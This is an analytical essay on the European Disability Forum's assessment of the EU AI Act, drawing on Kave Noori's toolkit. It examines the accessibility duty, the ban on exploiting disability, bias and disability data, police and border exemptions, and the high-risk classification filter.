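# The European Disability Forum's assessment of the EU AI Act, voiced by Kave Noori

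## Who gave the verdict and what it said

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sets rules for the companies that build AI systems and the organisations that use them, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. That March, the European Disability Forum (EDF), which represents disabled people's organisations across Europe, had called the law a "partial win on accessibility" in the title of a short press statement, *AI Act agreement*. EDF singled out one gain, the requirement that AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applications, be accessible to people with disabilities. Otherwise it saw "a few worthwhile provisions" in a law that fell short of the "gold standard" it had hoped for and did not go far enough to protect human rights.

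EDF's verdict was much more detailed on accessibility, where it pointed to a specific duty, than on human rights, where it listed no failings. It endorsed a "preliminary analysis" by other civil society organisations and quoted its president, Yannis Vardakastanis, who said the Act addresses human rights "but not as comprehensively as we hoped for" and asked the EU to close the gap with future initiatives. Other documents, some of which EDF wrote with allies, give the details.

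### EDF, Kave Noori and the texts

EDF is an independent non-governmental organisation run by people with disabilities and their families, and it says it represents 100 million Europeans. Since January 2023 it has had an AI project funded by the European AI & Society Fund. According to the project's web page, *Disability Inclusive Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the work runs to the end of 2027 and covers lobbying on the Act, technical standards and training for member organisations.

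Kave Noori became EDF's AI policy officer when the project began and was still its listed contact in November 2026. According to his CPDP conference profile, *Kave Noori*, he also writes weekly articles for the Swedish Data Protection Forum and sits on a Canadian technical committee on standards for accessible and equitable AI.

EDF's press statement lists Noori as a contact, alongside its communications coordinator, but does not quote him. His own views have to come from other texts. The earliest from 2024 that names him as a contributor is a joint analysis by a coalition of rights groups, dated 3 April, which Amnesty International carries as *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024). Its eleven named contributors also include staff of European Digital Rights (EDRi), Access Now and AlgorithmWatch. They checked the coalition's demands one by one and found most unmet.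 They objected to exemptions for security and border agencies, a rule that lets companies judge for themselves whether a system is high-risk, and weak remedies.

The joint analysis does not say who wrote each passage, so readers cannot attribute its remarks on facial recognition or the energy use of large models to Noori in particular. It is safer to attribute the accessibility passage to Noori, because its sentence saying that the Act "fulfills our call for accessibility" for high-risk systems reappears almost word for word in the guide Noori wrote six months later.

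The press statement came before the joint analysis. EDF lists the statement under March 2024 and the analysis under April, and the analysis links to the statement as further reading. The "preliminary analysis" that EDF endorsed in March must therefore be an earlier text, probably EDRi's. In *Policy updates* (2024), a briefing for its general assembly that spring, EDF distinguished a "cautious statement" by EDRi from the "thorough analysis" that the partners had also written.

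Noori's longest treatment of the law is the guide *A disability-inclusive Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). He wrote it for disability organisations that would have to deal with national regulators, and most of it is practical advice. A closing section on the Act's shortcomings is milder than the joint analysis. In it, Noori reports a complaint from EDF's "digital rights allies" that the EU should have based the law on rights instead of risks, and gives two reasons for taking it seriously. First, harms can accumulate. A disabled worker may face poor workplace adjustments, biased hiring and limited prospects for promotion, none of them ruinous alone, and end up permanently out of work. Second, people can face discrimination on several grounds at once, as when employers overlook racialised women with disabilities for promotion.

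The argument about cumulative harm has some merit as a criticism of the Act, which sorts AI by system and by use. Five mildly unfair systems in one person's life would each be assessed separately for compliance. Noori is still pragmatic, concluding that "the AI Act is what we have" and that disability organisations should make the most of it.

EDF launched the toolkit at a webinar on 15 October 2024, according to Autism-Europe's *Advocating for Autism in AI Regulation*. In EDF's report of the event, *How to advocate for disability-inclusive AI*, Noori credits EDF, EDRi and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) with getting accessibility and transparency requirements into the Act, and asks for these to be extended to general-purpose and low-risk AI. Other speakers made sharper legal criticisms. Karolina Iwańska of ECNL warned about the national security exemption, and Milla Vidina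 of Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, said the individual right to complain was not very strong.

### The structure of the Act

Noori compares the Act to a product safety law. It regulates how an organisation may use an AI system once other law allows the use, and in most cases does not itself give permission. In the toolkit's example, a police force needs a legal basis in national law or other EU law before it can use facial recognition, and the AI Act then sets the outer limits.

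This design helps to explain why EDF wanted so much from the Act. A product safety law works best on top of strong existing rights, and EU law gives disabled people few of them. In its *Position Paper on the European Commission Proposal for Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), EDF pointed out that EU legislation protected people with disabilities from discrimination only in employment and occupation. A directive to extend that protection to education, social protection, goods and services had been stuck since 2008 in the Council, where national governments legislate, and was still there in spring 2024. EDF therefore argued that the AI law had to address discrimination in its own text.

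The Act's duties fall mainly on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for non-private purposes. In Noori's example, OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT. EDF is a deployer because it runs an AI chatbot on its website.

What those actors must do depends on the system and its use:

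- Article 5 prohibits certain practices outright, including the exploitation of a person's vulnerability due to disability where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm.
- High-risk systems are lawful but strictly regulated. A system can fall into this class because of a listed use, such as hiring, exam grading or decisions on benefits, or because it is part of a regulated product.
- Article 50 imposes transparency duties, often under the label "limited risk". A chatbot's users must learn that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes need disclosure.
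- Spam filters, film recommendations and most other everyday AI carry next to no duties under the Act, though data protection and other laws still apply.

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, such as the language model inside a chatbot. Providers face extra obligations if their model poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society. The European Commission enforces these rules, while national authorities supervise most other AI.

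One product can fall under several of the Act's categories. In *A guide to monitor implementation in your country*, the toolkit's second edition, Noori (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that interviews job applicants. The chatbot must disclose that it is a machine, it is high-risk because it is used in recruitment, and its underlying language model is subject to the general-purpose rules.

In the first edition, Noori wrote that limited-risk systems are "legally referred to as General Purpose AI", which wrongly merges two separate parts of the law. Article 50 applies to what a system does in front of people, while the general-purpose rules apply to the model, whatever anyone later builds with it. The confusion seems to date from the negotiations. In an October 2023 explainer, EDF described "foundational models" as a new risk category and expected negotiators to place them under medium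 risk with extra obligations. The second edition corrects the error and says that general-purpose AI "is not a risk category".

The slip still affects EDF's main demand. In April 2024 the coalition wanted the accessibility duty to cover "low and medium risk AI systems". In the toolkit, Noori asked for the duty to be extended to general-purpose and low-risk AI, which meant the same thing while the toolkit treated "general-purpose" and "limited risk" as synonyms. The second edition no longer equates the two terms but keeps the wording of the demand. Read literally, the demand now leaves out systems whose only special duties are those of Article 50, such as an ordinary customer-service chatbot. This is surely an oversight and not a change of position, but a legislator would need EDF to restate the demand.

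### What EDF had asked for

EDF had said early on what would count as a full win rather than a "partial win". The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act contained no mandatory accessibility requirements. Providers of systems outside the high-risk class could merely commit to accessibility in voluntary codes of conduct. In its position paper that November, EDF called this paternalistic and a breach of the EU's obligations under the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. It wanted binding accessibility requirements for AI "irrespective of level of risk", and wanted them to cover instruction manuals too.

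EDF argued that inaccessibility is itself a danger. If the controls that let a human oversee a self-driving car are inaccessible, a disabled passenger cannot intervene. EDF repeated the point in its *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a paper it drafted with eight digital rights and civil liberties groups, and added that smart-home technology carries similar risks although it "would normally be considered" not high-risk. The smart home is the better example because hardly anyone disputes that a self-driving car is dangerous, whereas a voice-controlled door lock looks trivial to a legislator even though it may determine whether a person with limited mobility can leave the house. The 2022 paper also suggested that the AI law could refer to the detailed requirements for digital products and services already in the European Accessibility Act of 2019.

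Accessibility was only one of EDF's demands in 2021. It also wanted collective complaints, human rights impact assessments before anyone used a high-risk system, and a ban on emotion recognition outside narrowly defined research. It asked for a ban on most uses on the Commission's high-risk list, including AI that determines access to education, employment and public benefits. The accessibility duty that EDF later won applies to high-risk systems, so it largely covers systems EDF had wanted banned and leaves out the household and communication tools on which EDF had based some of its best arguments.

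The win came in the European Parliament in 2023. On 8 May, Agence Europe reported in *European Disability Forum calls on MEPs to ensure accessibility of artificial intelligence* (2023), EDF publicly called on members to write accessibility obligations into the law. Two committees were due to vote on 11 May. Later that year, in the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Kave Noori and Marine Uldry from the European Disability Forum*, Noori and Uldry, EDF's human rights policy coordinator, said that "hard work and some miracles" had persuaded the members in charge of the file to add mandatory accessibility for high-risk AI "about 3 days before the vote". They did not say which vote, but the committee vote fits the dates best.

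This account comes only from EDF, in an interview with the body that funds its AI work. EDF has been consistent, though. Its October 2023 explainer describes the requirement as "suggested by us", and its general assembly briefing calls the final clause "EDF's amendment". The Commission's draft had no such clause and Parliament's text did, so EDF's claim of influence is plausible, though hard to check.

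When the full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, EDF issued a critical statement, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, subtitled "European Parliament misses chance to ensure accessibility". EDF objected that the political groups had tabled no amendments to cover all AI systems, although a system of medium or low risk for most people can become high-risk for a disabled person who cannot operate it. Nine months later, in March 2024, EDF counted the same narrow clause as a victory because it was now comparing it with the possibility of having no clause at all. In the interview, Noori and Uldry had worried that national governments might not accept even the narrow version in the final negotiations.

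Negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act on 9 December 2023, and Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*. The Council approved it in May, and the text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July. Most duties were to apply in stages after that, but a 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, has delayed some of them.

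Other disability organisations judged the result much as EDF did. After the March vote, the European Union of the Deaf (EUD) quoted the "partial win" line in *Historic Moment as the EU Parliament adopts the first ever piece of legislation*. Its own criticism was harsher, calling the accountability framework for high-risk AI "too weak" and much of the language on fundamental rights empty. EUD welcomed the accessibility duty and the ban on exploiting disability but noted, among other gaps, that no rule requires training data to reflect the diversity of disability, including deaf people.

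EUD's criticism that Article 21 leaves out national sign languages is one of its weaker points. The words it quoted concern a language that "the authority" can easily understand, so the rule covers paperwork for regulators, not information for the public. In its *Latest campaign updates*, the European Blind Union also praised the accessibility requirements but expressed regret over fundamental rights, and it sent readers to EDF for the analysis. The agreement among the three organisations shows that the disability movement shared EDF's view, but it adds little independent evidence that the view was right, because two of them relied on EDF's work.

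## What disabled people gained, and where the gains stop

### The accessibility duty

EDF's main win is Article 16(l) of the AI Act, a single line that requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that each system "complies with accessibility requirements in accordance with" two older EU directives. The duty binds only providers, so an employer who buys recruitment software that a blind applicant cannot use does not breach it, although the company that sold the software may.

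The Web Accessibility Directive of 2016 covers the websites and mobile apps of public bodies. The European Accessibility Act of 2019 covers certain consumer products and services, including computers, smartphones, cash machines, e-books, banking and online shops. Ireland's National Disability Authority (2026) notes that the Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025 to any company trading in the EU, wherever it is based.

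Much of the software on the AI Act's high-risk list falls outside both directives. A program that ranks job applicants for a private company is neither a public website nor a consumer product. The value of EDF's win therefore depends on the meaning of "in accordance with". On a narrow reading, a high-risk system must meet the directives' requirements only where the directives already apply, so Article 16(l) adds almost nothing. On a broad reading, every high-risk system must meet those requirements.

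Noori assumes the broad reading in the toolkit, and the law firm Hogan Lovells, in *EU AI Act*, also treats the clause as more than a cross-reference. This is probably right, because under Recital 80, in the Act's explanatory preamble, providers should build accessibility into high-risk systems from the design stage, which suggests that the clause was meant to have an effect of its own. But courts have had no occasion to decide, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet. It is also unclear whether providers can rely on the directives' exemptions, such as the one for disproportionate burdens.

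Even on the broad reading, the accessibility duty does not cover some high-risk systems. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to AI in cars, trains and aircraft, and Article 16 is not one of them. The Commission must take account of the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems when it writes AI rules under the separate laws for those products, but those requirements do not include accessibility. So the duty EDF won does not apply to a self-driving car with inaccessible controls, one of EDF's main examples in 2021.

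### How a provider shows compliance

A provider can show that a system is accessible by following EN 301 549, a technical standard from the three European standards bodies. It breaks accessibility into testable requirements. ETSI's *Accessibility requirements for ICT products and services* (2025), the draft of the newest version, starts from goals such as use without vision, without hearing or with limited cognition, and gives a test procedure for each requirement. Following the standard is voluntary, but once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a product that meets it also meets the directives.

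In both editions of the toolkit, Noori recommended EN 301 549 as a way to show compliance with both the Web Accessibility Directive and the European Accessibility Act. But the version then in force, from 2021, supported only the Web Accessibility Directive, and the Commission later asked for a revision to cover the Act too, as EDF's Antonucci Rezende (2026) explains in *New European Standard on digital accessibility is out*.

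The standards bodies published the revision on 2 September 2026. A new annex matches its clauses to the requirements of the European Accessibility Act. The revision also replaces version 2.1 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the international rules for websites, with version 2.2. Among other things, version 2.2 limits how often a website can make people retype information they have already given, and restricts logins that depend on memory or puzzles. Both changes would help an applicant with a cognitive disability get through a recruitment portal. Hidde adds in *New EN 301 549 adopted* that the requirement on user preferences now appears in the chapters on web pages and documents as well as the one on software. The National Disability Authority expects the Commission to cite the new version on 16 December 2026. Until then the 2021 version stays in force.

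The standard limits EDF's win in two ways. It covers whether people can operate a system but not whether the system treats them fairly, so a fully accessible ranking tool could still put every blind applicant at the bottom of the list. Job applicants also may never use the software that ranks them, so Article 16(l) mainly helps disabled recruiters who use it.

The other limit is that accessibility does not have to be part of the conformity assessment the Act requires before a high-risk system goes on sale. The assessment covers matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy, but the Act lists accessibility separately, among the provider's general obligations. A provider could therefore complete the procedure without anyone trying the system with a screen reader.

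### The tools outside the duty

Noori's main unresolved complaint is that the accessibility duty covers only high-risk systems. Many of the AI tools that disabled people use every day are not high-risk. Noori's examples are personal assistants, text and speech generators, image describers and voice-controlled devices. In the toolkit's second edition, Noori (2025) keeps both this complaint and the first edition's concession that such tools may still have to be accessible if the Web Accessibility Directive or the European Accessibility Act covers them.

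Noori gives that concession too little attention, especially since the European Accessibility Act began to apply between the two editions. The table shows how the rules would probably work for six everyday tools.

| Tool | Duty under Article 16(l) | Duty under the two directives |
|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant built into a phone or computer | No | Yes, as part of the device's operating system |
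| Chatbot on a public authority's website | Only if high-risk | Yes |
| Shopping assistant in an online shop | No | Yes, unless the shop is a very small business |
| Image-describing app | No | Probably for sign-up and payment, less clearly for the descriptions |
| Voice-controlled door lock | No | Probably not |
| Meeting transcription software for a private office | No | Probably not |

The gap Noori identifies is therefore narrower than his list suggests, because phones, online shops and public websites already have accessibility rules. It is widest in the home and in private workplaces, where neither directive covers much of the equipment. This supports the argument about smart homes that EDF and its allies made in 2022.

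But legal coverage does not guarantee an accessible product. The toolkit describes a chatbot that Sweden's public health advice line, 1177, introduced alongside its nurses. Researchers at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm evaluated it in 2023 and found that people with various disabilities could not use it. Noori places the case under high-risk AI, but the Act's list covers emergency triage, and a general advice service may not qualify. The more obvious law is the Web Accessibility Directive, which had applied to public websites since 2020, yet the chatbot was still inaccessible.

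Noori asks for the accessibility duty to be extended to general-purpose AI, but this would raise a problem. The toolkit's glossary gives the example of Be My AI, an app that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 model to describe images to blind people. GPT-4 itself has no screen or buttons, so the duty would have to fall on the app.

Even then, EN 301 549 would test little of what matters to the app's users. According to ETSI's draft, the standard is not meant for assistive technologies designed specifically for disabled people, apart from one technical clause. The draft's examples of assistive services include AI that changes the reading level of a document. The standard also doesn't measure whether an image describer reads a medicine label correctly, which is what a blind user most needs to know. EDF would need to ask for rules on output quality as well as access to the tool.

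The Act has two smaller accessibility provisions outside the high-risk class. Article 50(5) requires the notices about chatbots and deepfakes to meet "the applicable accessibility requirements". A screen reader should therefore be able to read out the notice that a chatbot is a machine, even if the rest of the chatbot is unusable. Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct, which can include accessibility for people with disabilities. Noori advises disability organisations to help write these codes and to work with consumer groups, which know product safety law. The voluntary codes are roughly what the Commission offered for low-risk AI in 2021 and EDF rejected as paternalistic.

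### The ban on exploiting disability

Article 5(1)(b) is the only original ban in the Act that names disability. It applies when three things are true:

- An AI system exploits a vulnerability that a person or group has because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
- The aim or the effect is to materially distort the person's behaviour.
- The distortion causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

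There must be a causal link from the exploitation to the changed behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm. The company does not have to intend any of this, and the harm need not have happened yet.

In the toolkit's first edition, Noori gave an example of what EDF believed the ban would cover. A person with limited mobility uses a virtual assistant such as Alexa to lock doors, turn on lights and shop. The assistant takes advantage of this by recommending premium services and home automation products, and pressures the user into buying things they do not need.

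The first difficulty is how vulnerability is defined. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, which the second edition of the toolkit explains, describe the protected people as those with "more limited capacity to recognise or resist" manipulation. Noori points out that a wheelchair user is not necessarily easier to deceive than anyone else, and concludes that the general ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) would usually apply instead.

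A reasonable reply to this rests on the word "resist". Someone who needs the assistant to lock the front door cannot simply unplug it when it becomes pushy. A company that used its knowledge of that dependence to increase the pressure would be exploiting the disability itself, even if the customer fully understood what was happening.

The assistant would also have to distort the user's behaviour. An ordinary product recommendation would not be enough, because the guidelines do not prohibit lawful persuasion. An assistant that delayed a command to lock the door until the user answered a sales offer would come much closer.

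Harm is the hardest part to establish. The guidelines cover financial harm, and one of their examples is a system that uses subliminal messages to make people buy things at significant cost. In Noori's summary, the harm must have a "substantial negative impact" on a person's physical, psychological or financial well-being. An unwanted subscription at €10 a month costs €120 a year, which would probably not be enough on its own. Several such charges over a few years might qualify if the person lives on disability benefits, since Recital 29 of the Act includes harms that build up over time. Noori's example does not mention sums, but unneeded premium services are more likely to be a nuisance than a serious loss. The guidelines also call for a narrow interpretation, because breaches of Article 5 carry the Act's highest fines.

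The general ban in Article 5(1)(a) would not help this user much. It requires techniques that are subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive, and proof that they impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. An assistant that openly nags its owner might neither use such techniques nor impair that ability. The user could therefore fall outside both bans, and would probably do better under EU consumer law, which prohibits aggressive sales practices without requiring significant harm.

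The second edition replaces the home assistant with two of the Commission's examples: a therapeutic chatbot that pushes expensive medical products on people with intellectual disabilities, and a system that finds women and girls with disabilities online and targets them with abuse. These fit the ban much better, but they also show that the ban is likely to protect few people, mostly those whose disability makes it harder to recognise manipulation or fend off abuse.

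### Bias and disability data

Article 10 addresses a more common danger, that a system works less well for disabled people because of its data. Providers of high-risk systems who train models with data must document where the data came from, how they prepared it and what they assumed about it. They must also look for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the deployer will use the system. This partly addresses the European Union of the Deaf's complaint about training data, although Article 10 does not mention disability by name.

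The toolkit illustrates bias with a 2021 study in which Pranav Narayanan Venkit and Shomir Wilson examined software that scores how positive or negative a sentence is. "My neighbour is a tall person" scored 0.00. Replacing "tall" with "mentally handicapped" lowered the score to -0.10, and replacing it with "blind" lowered it to -0.50. Noori then imagines a hate speech filter that deletes anything below -0.30. It would allow the offensive term "mentally handicapped" but delete a plain statement that someone is blind, so blind people's posts about their own lives could be removed.

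Noori invented the cut-off, and the scores come from tools that predate today's language models. Hate speech filters are also not on the Act's high-risk list, so Article 10 would not normally apply to them. The toolkit's credit scoring example is better because credit scoring is on the list. Some banks have judged creditworthiness partly by whether applicants capitalise words correctly, which puts people with dyslexia at a disadvantage.

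Noori also argues that some uses of AI are wrong even when the system is accurate. A passage about social scoring in the second edition contains a good example, in which an authority is deciding how much help a person with reduced mobility needs with showering and cuts the help because of a history of heavy drinking. That information may be correct, but it is irrelevant to how much help the person needs, so better data would not fix the problem. The remedy has to be a ban or a limit on what the authority can consider, which is a sound reason for EDF not to treat bias testing as a substitute for prohibitions.

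Testing for bias often requires knowing who is disabled, which EU data protection law treats as sensitive information. The 2024 text of Article 10 let providers of high-risk systems use this information in exceptional cases, when it was strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. Providers had to restrict access to the information and delete it afterwards.

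The AI Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, widens this permission. According to the European Disability Forum's *6 ways the AI Omnibus weakens protections for persons with disabilities*, developers and users of AI can now process sensitive data without individual consent to detect and correct bias, under certain conditions for any AI system. EDF accepts that the aim is fairness but objects that the change opens up highly sensitive data. It also repeats warnings from civil society and human rights bodies that the change makes large-scale processing normal.

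The case for the change is fairly strong. An employer cannot find out whether its software rejects disabled applicants more often without knowing which applicants are disabled. The company that built the software may never see those results, so it makes sense to let the employer run the check. Systems outside the high-risk list can also be biased, as Noori's own example of a hate speech filter shows. EDF is in an awkward position because it urges its members in the toolkit to push for "thorough bias testing".

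But more data may not solve the problem. Venkit and Wilson used test sentences to expose the bias against the word "blind", without any blind person's records. Tests that do need real records often have too few. Suppose that 2,000 people apply for jobs, ten of them blind, and the software shortlists a fifth of all applicants. Even if it treated blind applicants like everyone else, there would be about an 11% chance that none of the ten made the shortlist, so an employer could not tell whether the cause was bias or chance. Grouping all disabled applicants together would give bigger numbers, but good results for wheelchair users could then hide bad results for deaf people.

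Fraud detection systems look for unusual cases, and Noori observes that disabled people tend to stand out in statistics and so attract more scrutiny. Collecting more records about them would not solve this, because their cases would still be unusual.

EDF's objection is most convincing for systems outside the high-risk class. Under Article 10, a provider that uses disability data to look for bias in a high-risk system must also act on what it finds. For other systems, the Omnibus lets companies use the data, but the Act still does not require them to correct any bias.

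## Which systems escape the strict rules

A provider must test for bias and build in accessibility only if the Act applies to its system and classes it as high-risk. Much of the joint analysis published by Amnesty International concerns systems that fall outside the Act or its high-risk category, and police and border agencies get the most leeway.

### Police, borders and national security

Article 2(3) exempts an AI system from the entire Act if a state or company uses it exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The joint analysis warned that governments could invoke national security to introduce biometric mass surveillance without any of the Act's safeguards. In the toolkit, Noori accepts the usual reply that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. His coalition partners rejected it, arguing that EU case law requires exceptions to be assessed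 case by case.

The case law supports them only in part. In 2020, in a case brought by the French group La Quadrature du Net, the EU's Court of Justice held that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. But that case concerned telecoms companies' duties to keep customer data, and the Court accepted that surveillance a state carries out by itself may be a matter for national law.

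The word "exclusively" also narrows the exemption. Under Recital 24, a system built for an intelligence service comes under the Act once police use it against ordinary crime. The coalition's more practical complaint, that the Act has no procedure for checking whether a government's national security claim is genuine, is harder to answer.

Emotion recognition affects disabled people more directly. Article 5(1)(f) prohibits AI that infers emotions from biometric data, such as facial expressions or tone of voice, in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Police and migration authorities may still use it as a high-risk system, so a deaf teacher who is protected from it in the classroom could still be subjected to it at the border. Deployers must normally tell people that emotion recognition is in use, but Article 50 waives this duty for systems the law permits for detecting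 or investigating crime.

Noori supports the criticism with a three-page conference paper from 2018, in which Irene Rogan Shaffer examined how facial expression software performs on deaf adults and their children. According to the toolkit, such software misclassified grammatical signals in sign language as negative emotions such as aggression. In American Sign Language, for example, lowered eyebrows mark questions with words like "who" and "why". The software could therefore classify a deaf traveller as angry for asking why an officer has stopped them.

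The toolkit also describes an audit that the Eticas Foundation published in August 2023. Eticas tested an algorithm without informing its developer and found that the algorithm misjudged the ages of people with Down's syndrome, with errors ranging from 16 years too young to 23 years too old. Noori concludes that this shows how wrong facial recognition can be for disabled people. The audit doesn't fully support this conclusion, because estimating an age is a different task from matching a face to a photograph, and software can do one badly and the other well. The audit is more relevant to asylum, where an applicant's age determines whether they receive the protections due to a child.

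Both tests are too old to give an error rate for software that an agency would buy in 2026. Noori's better evidence is a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, which doesn't depend on the software. It disputed the assumption that facial movements consistently reflect emotions, and found large variations between cultures, situations and individuals. A newer model may measure a frown more precisely and still misidentify the emotion behind it. Lawmakers acknowledged these scientific doubts in Recital 44 of the Act and banned most uses of the technology in schools and workplaces, but they still allowed agencies that can detain people to use it.

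The best reply is that the Act authorises none of this. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that a police or border system can be on the high-risk list and still be unlawful under other EU or national law.

This reply is stronger than Noori allows. He writes that the Act does not let member states ban AI lie detectors for migrants through legislation, and advises disability organisations to seek government policies against them instead. But he also reads the Act as a product safety law, which means that authorities need a legal basis elsewhere before using them. A parliament that refuses to provide one has in effect banned the practice, at least where EU law does not supply the basis. Recital 63 supports this, since it lists polygraphs and emotion detection as matters that other laws may restrict, so EDF's members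 could probably ask for a statute.

### Facial recognition and the closed register

For live facial recognition, the Act leaves the choice to member states explicitly. Article 5(1)(h) prohibits police from using it in public spaces, with three exceptions:

- searching for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack
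- finding suspects in serious crimes listed in an annex, such as murder and terrorism

The joint analysis objected that these exceptions allow some uses to be legalised for the first time in the EU. But police can rely on an exception only if their country has passed a law allowing it, and the ban remains complete in countries without such a law. Police also need approval from a judge or an independent authority, which in urgent cases can follow within 24 hours. The first exception might benefit some disabled people, such as a person with dementia who has wandered from home.

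Noori advises EDF's members to campaign for a full national ban on live facial recognition. The toolkit gives 2 February 2025 as the deadline for states that want to allow it, but that is only the date the EU ban took effect. A state can still pass a law allowing it later, so the campaign needs to continue even in countries without one.

A more serious criticism concerns recorded footage. Police who cannot scan a live camera feed may still run facial recognition on the recording, as a high-risk use. The coalition considered this just as invasive as live recognition. Noori gives the example of Hungary, which criminalised participation in the Pride parade in 2025 and threatened to identify those who took part.

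Under Article 26(10), police must have a link to a criminal offence, a threat of one or a missing person, and they must seek authorisation within 48 hours. But the offence does not have to be serious, and police need no authorisation for the initial identification of a suspect based on facts linked to the offence. Police would often want the software for this purpose, so the coalition was right to call the safeguards easy to circumvent.

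These limits also take effect late. Under the European Union's AI Omnibus, the rules for listed high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities that are in service before then have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly.

Disabled people may not find out that an agency uses such systems. The Act sets up a public database of high-risk AI, but systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Entries there also leave out some information, such as the description of a system's input data and operating logic.

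There is a case for some secrecy, because suspects could exploit details of how a police tool works. But the closed section also hides whether an authority uses a tool and for what purpose, and knowing this would seldom help a suspect much. A deaf traveller flagged as aggressive would have no register to consult. Noori proposes national rules requiring police to disclose which high-risk systems they use and for what purpose. This would not require reopening the EU law.

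### The high-risk filter

Companies outside policing have their own way out. The Act's high-risk list covers eight areas, including employment, education and essential services, but Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that a system with a listed use is not high-risk after all. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
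- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A listed system that profiles people always remains high-risk. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, finances, reliability or behaviour.

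Lawmakers added the filter to keep the rules proportionate. Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, every system with a listed use would have been high-risk. A strict reading could have put a program that finds duplicate documents in an asylum office under the same rules as one that assesses asylum claims. Under Recital 53, the filter is for systems that do not affect the substance of a decision. The joint analysis blamed the filter on heavy lobbying by industry and concluded that risk classification had become "a self-regulatory exercise".

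A benefits office might use a tool to sort incoming documents into fixed folders, such as medical reports, proof of income and identity papers. The European Commission gives a similar example from a visa office and considers that it could count as a narrow procedural task, provided the software does not rank or hide documents or label some as less useful. If the benefits office's tool started to put specialists' reports above those of family doctors, it would be evaluating evidence and would no longer qualify.

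The other tool gives each claimant a fraud score. It processes personal data to predict how a person will behave, which is profiling, so the provider cannot use the filter. Having a caseworker make the final decision does not change this because, according to the European Commission, a provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring human involvement.

However, the profiling rule applies only to uses on the high-risk list. The entry on public benefits covers AI that evaluates eligibility or helps to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, but it does not mention fraud. An agency could argue that the entry does not cover its score because the score only selects cases for investigation. This is probably wrong, because the agency investigates to decide whether to stop or reclaim payments, but the text leaves room for dispute.

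Noori reports that fourteen organisations, including the disability group APF France handicap, have gone to court over a risk score used by France's family benefits fund. They argue that the score treats disabled people and other marginalised groups as suspects. Noori's list of high-risk uses is too broad because it includes fraud detection in financial services, which the Act expressly leaves out of its entry on credit scoring.

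The document sorter may cause harm too. The European Commission suggests that software which finds incomplete forms and has them sent back to the applicant could also escape the strict rules. Although this software doesn't judge the claim, a returned form may mean weeks without money for someone with an intellectual disability who struggled to fill it in the first time. Under the draft guidelines, a system only has to meet one of the four conditions to be exempt, even if some risk remains.

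A filtered system is also exempt from the accessibility duty that EDF won. The AI Act would not require the company that sells the document sorter to make it usable for a blind caseworker, although other accessibility law may apply.

### Is the filter self-regulation?

The coalition was right that the provider makes the first decision and needs nobody's approval. Parliament's 2023 version of the Act would have required the provider to notify a national authority, which would have had three months to object, but the final text dropped this step. The provider must now document its reasoning before selling the system, register the system in the EU database and show the reasoning to national authorities on request.

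Calling the law "self-regulatory" still goes too far. The authorities can examine a system, overrule the provider and fine it for misclassifying the system to avoid the rules. The joint analysis also leaves out the profiling rule, which keeps many of the systems that worry EDF in the high-risk class, including most software that scores job applicants. The coalition also overstated the exemption for police suppliers when it wrote that they would not have to register filtered systems. They do have to register them, but in the closed section and without giving reasons.

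In its draft, the European Commission also proposes interpreting the four conditions narrowly and treating linked components as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision. A company could not, for example, split its fraud score into five harmless-looking modules and exempt each one. In the general part of the draft, the Commission adds that a company cannot escape the rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while advertising the system for them.

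The guidelines are not binding, and the May 2026 text was a draft for consultation. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Only the Court of Justice can settle what Article 6(3) means.

The bigger weakness is that an authority has to notice a doubtful classification before correcting it. In November 2025, the Commission's original Omnibus proposal sought to abolish registration for filtered systems. Parliament and the Council kept registration but required less detail, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

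The European Union describes the change as a simplification that does not undermine protection. Under the change, the public entry no longer includes the summary of why the provider considers the system not high-risk or the list of member states where the system is available. The provider still has to name the condition it relies on and describe the system's purpose.

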